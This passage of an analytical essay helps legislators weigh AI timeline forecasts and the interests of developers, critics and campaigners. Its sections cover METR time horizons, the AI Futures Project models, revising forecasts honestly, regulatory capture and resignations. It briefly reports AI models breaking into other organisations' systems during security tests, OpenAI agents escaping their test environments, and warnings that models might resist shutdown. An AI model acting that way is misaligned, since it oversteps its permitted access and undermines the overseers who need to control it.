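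In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), under a full title that also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. A month-long research project requires a lot of such judgement, so a forecaster who treats a "one-month coding task" as equivalent to "one month of a researcher's work" is adding an assumption that the trend does not support.

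### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, uses a quantitative model that it released at the end of 2025 and has revised several times. The original version worked roughly like this:

1. The forecaster enters past and expected trends in computing power and in the number of human researchers. These determine the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
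2. The model relates effective compute to METR's time horizons, and the forecaster chooses the horizon at which an "automated coder" would exist. By this the project means an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
3. As AI takes over coding, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster. AI also improves at "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running.
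4. Better AI speeds up research further, until AI can replace human researchers altogether. Repeated runs with different parameter values give a range of dates.

The second step requires the most judgement, because nobody has observed an automated coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had changed two of his estimates. He shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, citing METR's new data and new models. He also cut the required horizon, at 80 percent reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

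A simple exponential projection shows roughly how much each change matters. It starts from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes in February 2026 and counts 2,000 working hours to a year. With his old estimates, it gives a date in late 2031. The shorter doubling time, which came from data on new systems, brings this forward by about 18 months, to early 2030. The lower requirement, which came from a change of mind about what an automated coder needs, brings it forward by another 6, to late 2029. His published median was still earlier because the forecasting model behind it lets progress accelerate. A committee could reasonably ask him whether a disappointing AI system would have led him to raise the requirement again.

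In August the authors themselves wrote that this method had "huge weaknesses", since it is unclear which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the threshold, one from AI companies' revenue and one from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They preferred uplift. In the simple version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an automated coder:

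months needed = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was already 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. Reaching 20 would therefore take log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings, which gives a date around May 2028. But his estimate of current uplift was a compromise between very different sources. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's employees had estimated it at about 4. A METR study had measured between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. All else equal, an uplift of 4 gives September 2027 and an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030. Using the developer's own survey therefore gives a date more than two and a half years earlier than using the lowest outside measurement.

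The forecasters acknowledged that they might have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. They tried to set the parameters before seeing the results, but Eli Lifland had already seen the simple version's results when he set his. This disclosure is useful, and a committee can ask any modeller whether they chose their inputs before seeing the results.

### The dispute over the earlier model

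The project had used a different model for AI 2027 in April 2025. One of its main assumptions was that horizons might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timeline models that focused on this assumption.

If the first doubling takes T months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months. The total never exceeds 10T, so with a first doubling of 4 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months. Ten doublings take 26 months and twenty take 35, so making the target a thousand times more demanding delays it by only 9 months, compared with 40 months under ordinary exponential growth. The forecast from such a model depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and rather little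 on the measured horizons. Titotal argued that the team had given weak reasons for the shape and that it fitted METR's historical data badly when run backwards. He also found that a graph the team had circulated did not show the model's actual curves.

Lifland accepted some of titotal's corrections, including the one about the graph, but defended faster-than-exponential growth. He argued that people can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that fully matched them would have no finite horizon, and a trend can reach infinity in finite time only if its doublings get shorter. This is a fair argument that doublings must shorten at some point if AI is ever to match people in this way. It does not show that they have started to shorten or that 10 percent is the right figure, and the date depends on both.

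Lifland had never fully trusted the model's output. The model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes he couldn't identify. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked closer to the truth. The authors also wanted other methods, partly because disagreement about the shape of the curve could lead to vastly different predictions. Titotal's criticism of the model therefore holds up well, but it is much weaker evidence that AI will arrive late, because a poor argument can still lead to a roughly correct date.

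### Surveys, platforms and insiders

Survey organisers influence the result more than any one respondent does, because they decide whom to invite, how to word the questions and how to combine the answers. People with strong views may also be more willing to reply. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so a change in its median forecast may come partly from a change in who answered.

On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, any registered user can give probabilities for a question and update them at any time, and the site combines these into a community forecast. Every question has rules for how the site will settle it, which prevents some of the evasion that vague claims allow. But the people who choose to forecast AI are probably unusually interested in it, and they can see the community forecast before giving their own. They also have little chance to learn from their errors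 on questions about the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts to calibrate against among the field's main weaknesses.

Insiders may have the best evidence, but outsiders can rarely check it. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR extensive access to estimate how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR described what was missing as far as it could, and acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. This makes the estimate considerably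 better than Anthropic's word alone, but a reader still has to trust METR's judgement about the withheld evidence.

Insiders can also publish figures that weaken the case for the most dramatic forecasts. In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and on 35 percent of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. The gains are rapid, but the success rates suggest a 50 percent horizon of only a few hours on the company's own work, far below the 12 hours or more that METR had measured for leading systems by February. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what AI can do in practice. His claim about the present level is well supported. His claim about speed is more debatable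 because it concerns 80 percent reliability between June and October, a short period for establishing a trend.

### How the forecasts moved

After AI 2027 came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their median AGI forecasts later over the rest of the year. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares the changing forecasts of 15 people and groups, using roughly similar definitions. The Metaculus community, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford also moved their medians later in that period. Only one of the 15, Benjamin Todd, moved earlier during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed a forecast moved it earlier.

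The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They use the term, roughly, for AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such AI a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

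Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, so large an effect by November had less than a 4 percent chance. They said the model was wrong and examined why, but reached no firm conclusions. They also extrapolated several other trends, which mostly pointed to 2027 or the first half of 2028.

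That agreement is weaker than it looks, because some of the other trends came from Anthropic's own data on how much of its research AI performs, or from self-reported speedups, and METR's estimate also came from inside Anthropic. By Goldman's reasoning, sources that would share the same error add little to each other. The revision also depends on using the middle of METR's range. At the bottom, 1.3 times, the same reasoning would put AI's contribution at about 1.2 times. The authors assumed that same figure for May in one of their calculations, so there would have been hardly any acceleration since the spring. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also thought that many people were responding to evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier.

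In AI Impacts' surveys, the median forecast on the question about tasks has moved earlier each time, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Measured from the date of each survey, the wait fell from 38 years to 24 and then to 18. If researchers had kept predicting the same wait, the median would have moved two years later between 2022 and 2024, but it moved 18 years earlier.

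### Telling honest revision from goalpost-moving

A forecaster who never changes a date is ignoring evidence, so revision alone should not count against anyone. FutureSearch states a principle that helps here: good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which way they will update. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 30 percent chance. If he thinks there is a 60 percent chance of a test result that would raise this to 40 percent, the opposite result must lower it to 15 percent, because his present figure has to equal the average of the later ones:

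0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15% = 30%

If no result could lower his figure, he should have raised it already.

This rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, but not to median dates. Suppose the forecaster in the earlier example, whose most likely year for AGI was 2027 but whose median was the end of 2029, gives each year after 2029 a 5 percent chance. If 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI and he learns nothing else, his median moves to 2032 only because those two years have dropped out. So when critics see a forecast date move later, the forecaster may have honestly updated the same forecast. Critics can instead ask for the same probability each time, such as the chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and watch whether that changes.

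One test of honest revision is whether the forecaster said in advance what would change the estimate. In the pilot study of faster AI progress mentioned earlier, which METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters said how several possible test results would change their estimates. Success on month-long research projects would change the superforecasters' estimates a good deal but the experts' hardly at all. Neither group thought that AI beating people at day-long tasks would tell them much, since many already expected it. Anyone in the pilot who later called success at day-long tasks a turning point would have to explain the change. Developers seldom provide anything comparable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but said a more precise one with milestones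 along the way would have been better.

A second test is whether the forecaster has moved in both directions. Kokotajlo and Lifland have, moving their forecasts later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. According to FutureSearch's chart, Amodei also moved his later in 2025, which is some evidence that he doesn't always find a reason to bring the date closer. A short run of moves in one direction proves little by itself. If each direction were equally likely every time, three moves in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time. Seven in a row would do so less than 2 percent of the time, so a run that long would suggest that the forecaster keeps responding too little to the evidence.

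The third test is whether old forecasts remain public in their original wording. The AI Futures Project has left AI 2027 online, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events and found that progress had been slower. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee wrote that forecasts only a month old were already much too conservative. Old forecasts are less useful if the milestone keeps changing. The AI Futures Project has published medians for AGI, the automated coder and the superhuman researcher, so a legislator should follow one of them at a time.

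Forecasters can pass all three tests and still be wrong, because the tests detect evasion but reveal little about accuracy. The tests apply equally to people who expect slow progress. Naam, for example, could say now what would change his mind about OpenAI's figures. If the odds of success on its four-to-eight-hour tasks keep growing as they did between March and October, the success rate will pass 50 percent in about February 2027. A sceptic who thinks the trend will stall could predict in writing that the rate will still be below 50 percent in June, and agree to move his own dates earlier if it isn't.

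## Which way each party's interests push

If a forecaster's preferences influence the choices his method leaves open, his interests suggest whether his date will shift earlier or later, but they don't show whether his preferences had any influence. The legislator can work out most speakers' interests from public documents, without technical knowledge.

### Five questions about a speaker

For each speaker she should find out:

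- who the audience is
- what decision the speaker wants from it
- what he gains if it believes him
- what he loses if it believes him
- whether he says something different to investors, customers or courts

Amodei warned Congress and rival companies about a swarm. He wanted outside evaluators in every frontier company and an agreed limit on the pace of progress. If his audience believes him, Anthropic may get rules that suit it and a reputation for candour just before it sells shares. But it may also frighten its customers or get far harsher rules than it asked for. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) noted that within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI.

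When Anthropic registered for its share sale in October 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The whole filing ran to 335 pages. Its rival SpaceX listed its risks in 38 pages, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic therefore told investors much the same as it told politicians. This is weak evidence that it didn't invent the danger for Congress, because shareholders may sue a company that leaves a risk out of its filing but have little reason to complain if it lists too many.

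The founders' letter in the same filing presents Anthropic as a way to avoid AI's dangers. Amodei had already argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). So investors and customers hear that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic's AI is safer.

Anthropic was less consistent about its own accidents. Its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi, discusses a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes this letter. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and in September, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, it attributed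 the incidents to the models' own reckless reasoning. Amodei's essay that month used a similar incident at OpenAI to argue that the whole industry should slow down. The incidents may have differed, but a committee should notice when a speaker treats a rival's accident as more alarming than his own.

### Danger as advertising

Cynics give three main reasons for a heavy discount, and the simplest is that warning about an AI's dangers also advertises its abilities to customers and investors. Kinzinger, a former member of Congress, thinks that Altman, by predicting vanishing jobs, was telling investors they must not miss the boom. The investor Michael Burry called the September warnings "hype and puffery", according to Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous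 path*, Amodei repeated his forecast that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, which would interest any employer who wants a smaller payroll.

This theory explains claims that AI is powerful better than claims that it is dangerous. A developer can advertise a powerful product without calling it dangerous, as Jensen Huang does with Nvidia's chips. Customers who want a model they can control won't like reading that it might "resist shutdown", as Anthropic warned in its filing. If talk of extinction helped sell products, the heads of the largest technology companies would presumably use it too, but most of them have dismissed the idea. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was closer to hysteria than to a valid concern.

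In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi adds that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, and that the most worried ones keep resigning so they can speak. A company running a scare campaign would be unlikely to discourage such talk, though it might if it wanted only its chief executive to speak for it. On balance, the advertising theory gives the legislator good reason to discount a developer's dates, since an early date makes the product sound better, but less reason to discount his fears about extinction.

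### Danger as a distraction

Others suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation of what they do now. *AGI Hype*, an essay that makes this case, compares policies focused on AGI with policies focused on today's AI. If AGI arrives, its effect on the industry is unclear under either policy. If it doesn't, policies focused on today's AI limit the industry's power, while those focused on AGI let the industry profit from ordinary AI under loose rules. The industry therefore does best, according to the essay, when policy focuses on AGI.

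The conclusion depends on treating the two "unclear" results as equal. If AGI does arrive, strict rules on it could cost a developer far more than rules on copyright or transparency would have. The argument also assumes that legislators have a fixed amount of attention, so that time spent on extinction is taken from surveillance or data centres. In the autumn of 2026 the warnings led to hearings and bills for an industry that had faced few of either. It is harder to tell whether they delayed rules on present harms. Even if they did distract legislators, that would not be evidence about when AGI will arrive, and *AGI Hype* explicitly leaves timing out of its argument.

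### Regulatory capture

The most common charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that this is the normal result of regulation. A rule that brings one firm $100 million a year may cost each of 100 million customers one dollar, so only the firm has good reason to hire lobbyists. Stigler thought industries want the state to subsidize them, keep out new competitors, weaken substitutes and keep prices high. Townhall's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new long-distance carrier in 40 years of regulating American airlines. By Stigler's reasoning, a company that sells access to a closed AI model would want regulation to weaken open models, the obvious substitute.

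Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 why rules that serve both moral and commercial interests are popular. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applied this to Amodei and said that the preacher and the bootlegger are the same person in his case. The bootleggers' interest in the ban does not show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol.

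A firm can even profit from a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its rivals more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this raising rivals' costs, also in 1983. The firm gains if

extra profit from weaker competition > its own cost of compliance

Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, or 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year and 40 percent for one that takes in $500 million. A smaller company would presumably need a cheaper evaluator, but some of the cost is fixed. Amodei's September essay, as Townhall pointed out, does not mention product liability, which would cost a company more the more harm its products did. Asking a developer whether he would accept strict liability is a good way to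 find out if he wants safety rules in general or only those he can easily afford.

Kinzinger and Townhall both claim that Amodei's rules would crush start-ups, but the framework Anthropic published in June 2026 doesn't fit that claim well. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply only to developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would be exempt. The rules would most burden companies just above these thresholds, which are also the most likely to challenge the leaders next. They could also hit open models hard, since Anthropic wants an agency that can withdraw a dangerous model, and nobody can withdraw one that thousands of people have already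 downloaded.

A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress is better evidence of capture. By Calvin's account, it would have overridden much state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block an AI system. If so, Anthropic was asking for a weak regulator in place of several stronger ones, which fits Stigler's theory of capture. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Companies that wanted regulation as a barrier to entry might have welcomed that bill, unless they expected more favourable regulation from Washington.

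AI timelines matter to a firm seeking regulatory capture because they set the pace of lawmaking. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* observes that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate. The less time lawmakers have, the less likely they are to find anyone else. A deadline of 6 to 12 months therefore suits a company that has already written a bill, but an honest person who believed in that deadline would give the same one.

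Amodei named METR as the kind of group that should supply evaluators. METR takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. METR would also gain standing if the law required evaluators. Several of the fastest forecasts depend on METR's measurements, so these ties matter. Still, METR lowered its time-horizon estimates when it found an error, and it measured a much smaller speedup in coding than Anthropic's staff had estimated. That record is a reason to discount METR's claims only slightly. Accenture has a stronger reason than METR to please Anthropic, which pays it directly.

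### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text of AI 2027, answered the cynics in Astral Codex Ten in October 2026. He called all these stories "clearly false" and gave three reasons.

He argued first that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, citing a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and two of the founders of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. This is the right kind of comparison, because if people without a stake hold a view as often as people with one, the stake can't explain much of it. Hinton is an imperfect example, since he worked at Google until he began campaigning in 2023. More importantly, the comparison concerns whether AI is dangerous, and an academic's fear of extinction this century doesn't support a warning about next year.

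Someone who isn't paid by an AI company such as Anthropic may still share friends, donors and assumptions with its staff, and so be likely to make the same mistakes. *What just happened?*, a critical insider history of AI safety, complains that people in the field hardly ever criticised the companies building AGI until recently.

Alexander's second reason was that the leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped rival organisations could cooperate on safety. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that governments should regulate it. Musk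 called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. These statements are strong evidence that the leaders did not invent the danger to sell a product or secure a regulation, because neither was in prospect at the time.

Finally, he thought the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". Events since September support him to some extent. Zvi cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, and Kinzinger blames the industry's own warnings for much of the opposition to data centres. Yet Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), so the warnings can't have frightened investors much. Intelligent people also often adopt bad strategies, so the legislator can treat a foolish plan as less likely but can't rule it out on that ground alone.

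### What early conviction leaves unexplained

Alexander's reply is a good answer to the charge of deceit but a weaker one to the charge of sincere bias, and it strengthens the case for a selection effect. Suppose that in 2013 there were 10,000 talented engineers, and 200 of them believed superintelligence was coming and might be deadly. If 5 percent of the believers helped found an AI company, and only one in 2,000 of the others did, the founders would include ten believers and about five others. Two thirds of the founders would then hold a view that 2 percent of engineers held, whether or not it was true.

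Sincere bias could have kept the view in place afterwards. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that people inside the AI companies believe what they say, but sees no reason for anyone else to. He argues that nearly all of them belong to the Rationalist movement, an online community devoted to clearer thinking, and that their careers, fortunes and relationships depend on it. He likens the movement to a cult, which is unfair because its members constantly argue about their AI timelines in public. But his point about how much people stand to lose by changing their minds deserves attention, and some people inside the field agree with it. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a researcher who had become fairly sure that the problem of controlling AI would solve itself. When he told people, they asked whether he was more than 99 percent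 sure, and if not, whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1 percent.

Early conviction can't explain changes in what a person says, either. Altman warned of extinction in 2015, said in 2023 that he didn't think everyone would die, and was warning again in 2026. Both his evidence and his interests changed over those years. Amodei has been more consistent. He recommended testing and auditing to a Senate committee in 2023, long before any share sale, so an upcoming sale can't be why he wants audits. But his timeline of 6 to 12 months was new in September, and nothing he believed in 2013 supports it.

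### Speakers who want a late date, campaigners and governments

The same five questions apply to parties who oppose new rules. In September, Huang was speaking to investors and, by phone, to the president. He gains if governments allow more data centres and loses if they restrict chip sales. In 2023, he told a reporter who raised the dangers of AI that it was no different from how microwaves work, but he told another audience that AI would be able to reason within two to three years. He may well believe both claims, since a machine that can reason need not be dangerous, but both help him sell chips.

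Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, but Alexander points out that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Burry is known for betting on the 2008 housing collapse, and any investor who bets against AI companies profits when others lose confidence in them. Writers who have called AI overhyped for years would be embarrassed if it transformed the economy in 2028. Kinzinger urges readers to ask who benefits from each warning, and in the same article asks them for paid subscriptions. Each of these people has a reason to prefer one answer, though none of them is necessarily wrong.

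Safety campaigners gain from urgency, because donors have less reason to pay for work on a problem that is 40 years away, and legislators have less reason to meet the people who do it. In *The Flood*, Leicht expected employees of AI companies to become rich when their firms went public and to give much of the money to a handful of advocacy groups in Washington, which had "every incentive to guard their turf". Those groups would depend on fortunes that AI companies created. According to Townhall, Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. Townhall also reports that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's resignation belong to people whose groups receive money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, another Anthropic investor.

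These payments show only that the campaigners depend on their donors, though Townhall presents them as evidence of a scheme. A rich man who fears AI might well invest in the company he considers safest and also give money to its critics. The payments still matter to the legislator, because a campaigner who depends on such donors has reason to make AI sound both imminent and manageable by the right company. But Coxon's supporters wanted a pause, which would probably have hurt their donors' shares.

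Governments contain people with opposite interests. AI has driven much of America's recent growth, and ABC News notes that Trump has made deals with Silicon Valley firms that tie the economy more closely to their success. That gives the White House a reason to call the danger a hoax. A security agency gains staff, money and authority if the danger is real. In *Locked Down* (August 2026), Leicht observed that control over AI policy was already moving from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. He thinks the security risks are real but worries about the concentration of power that may follow. An agency can also keep its evidence secret, so a committee may find its claims harder to check than a company's.

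Interests can affect a claim about speed and a claim about danger differently:

| Speaker | Date that helps | Level of danger that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Developer raising money | Early | High for the industry, lower for its own product |
| Developer explaining its own accident | No clear preference | Low |
| Chip maker | Early | Low |
| Firm that could not afford new rules | Late | Low |
| Investor betting against AI shares | Late | No clear preference |
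| Safety campaigner | Early | High |
| Critic of present harms | Late | Low for extinction, high for harms today |
| White House that relies on AI for growth | Early | Low |
| Security agency seeking authority | Early | High |

More of these speakers have an interest in predicting an early date than a late one. A developer, a chip maker and a campaigner all gain from saying that powerful AI is close, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, even though they disagree about almost everything else. A legislator would learn more from hearing a firm that stood to lose from early rules say that AI was moving fast, or a campaigner say that there was plenty of time.

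### Statements against interest

People seldom say things against their own interests unless they believe them. For this reason, American courts admit some otherwise inadmissible hearsay when the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they thought it true.

Evan Hubinger made such a statement within hours of Coxon's resignation. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. He still worked there, and the company was about to ask the public for money. He may also have had a motive to say this, since his team matters more if the problem is unsolved. But he would know better than almost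 anyone whether Anthropic has a plan, so the legislator can give his remark considerable weight on that question. He has no comparable advantage in predicting when dangerous systems will arrive.

### Resignations as costly signals

Statements that cost nothing and that nobody can verify are cheap talk. An act can be more informative if someone who did not believe the claim would find it too expensive. In the simplest case this requires

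benefit to a non-believer < cost of the act < benefit to a believer

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became lead author of AI 2027, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Alexander reports that the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. The strength of this evidence depends on what he expected to lose when he refused, not on whether he eventually lost it. If he had thought the danger imaginary, he would have had to expect fame or satisfaction from speaking freely that was worth more to him than $2 million. That is possible but unlikely for a researcher who was not well known, so the refusal is good evidence that he was sincere.

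His sacrifice provides hardly any evidence about when AGI will arrive, because he might have refused just the same if he had expected it in 2035. His median forecast has since moved later and then earlier, by years in total, and the sacrifice supports each of those forecasts equally well. It also counts for less if he expected the world to end soon, since he would then have had little use for savings.

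Coxon's resignation cost him less than some accounts suggest. Alexander wrote that Coxon had likely given up millions of dollars in equity, but Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that shares vest after six, so none of his had vested. He gave up a good salary and the prospect of shares vesting two months later. He also said that the money barely affected his decision, which makes the sacrifice less informative, because giving something up is a strong signal only if the person values it. He kept his equity in OpenAI, his former employer, so he still had a financial stake in the industry he was denouncing. Karpf expected him to have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week.

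Critics have pointed to signs that the publicity was planned. The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon's own post, according to Townhall, and Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, cites reports that a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. Some campaigners openly urge employees of AI companies to quit and raise the alarm, a strategy that Zvi defends in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. A resignation can therefore be a tactic, but a sincere person who wants to be heard would also call a newspaper, so the legislator can learn almost nothing about Coxon's honesty from the publicity.

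Coxon had spent three years at two leading companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and was well placed to report that his colleagues "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he feared what racing would lead to later. His departure is evidence about the mood inside the companies and his own fears, not of a hidden discovery. It also doesn't show how likely he thought a catastrophe was, since he could have left for the same reason whether he put the chance at 5 percent or 50.

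Robert O'Callahan attracted less attention when he resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. He said AI was already progressing too fast. A committee could ask him how quickly computing power will grow, since he would have learned a good deal about that from his work. It should remember, though, that newspapers report the departures of engineers who are frightened by AI progress, while those who are disappointed by it will probably change jobs without any press coverage.

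### The companies' pauses and spending

In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by "at least six weeks" to improve security and alignment. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, said pretraining would now start in January. It also said that Anthropic had released two frontier models earlier in November and that its shares rose 5 percent on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

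How much a company gives up by losing six weeks depends on how fast AI is advancing. If time horizons double every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. Townhall estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so Anthropic may have given up roughly a third of its lead over them. That is a real sacrifice and evidence that the company takes its own security problems seriously, but it could do so and still think the 6-to-12-month warning exaggerated. OpenAI's pause in training its most advanced models is even weaker evidence about the future, because it followed incidents in which its agents had got out of their test environments. Any company in that position would have had legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem.

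Amodei has defended Anthropic's sincerity by citing a list of its actions, which Zvi discusses. They include delaying the release of its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, supporting export controls on chips and giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Refusing customers and giving away stock are stronger evidence than supporting export controls, because they cost Anthropic money under almost any theory of its motives. Export controls also hold back Chinese competitors, so a company that cared only about profit might support them.

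Calvin's opposing list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and a new safety policy that drops Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. He meant this as evidence against the company's commitment to safety, but the deals are also a stronger sign than any essay that it believes in rapid progress. No company would order that much computing power unless it expected AI to become far more useful and profitable quite soon. However, investors supply much of the money, and companies in past booms built on the same scale and were wrong. The dropped promise is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes, since a company that feared AI might still refuse to stop alone if it expected its rivals to carry on.

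### Why a motive does not refute a claim

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. When the objection is to the speaker's interests, it is also called the circumstantial ad hominem. Whether AI agents will be able to take over the internet by September 2027 depends on the agents and the internet's defences, not on Amodei's shareholding.

A speaker's interests still matter when their word is the main reason to believe a claim. Il Foglio complained that Amodei never explained how he got from one attack by OpenAI's agents to a takeover of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Because he left out the reasoning, his audience can only rely on his judgement, and his interests affect how far they should trust it. A speaker's interests matter much less to a claim that METR's time horizons have doubled several times since 2024, because other people can check it against METR's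 data. A committee can make motives less important by asking for the calculation behind a claim.

Readers of *AGI Hype* argued over this distinction. One commenter wrote that dishonest people may well have an incentive to predict AGI, but that this did not change his belief that it was imminent. The essay's author answered that policy should not rest solely on what the AI industry says. Both are right, because the industry's motives weaken its testimony, but someone with other evidence can still believe AGI is imminent.

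The opposite mistake is to accept a claim because the speaker has nothing to gain or has given something up. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is a reason to listen to him, but his forecasts need the same examination as anyone else's. Hot Air's writer tells readers that however cynical they are, they are "not cynical enough". A legislator who applied that advice evenly would have to dismiss Sacks and Huang along with Amodei, and nothing she heard would change her opinion.

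## Comparing interested forecasters with everyone else

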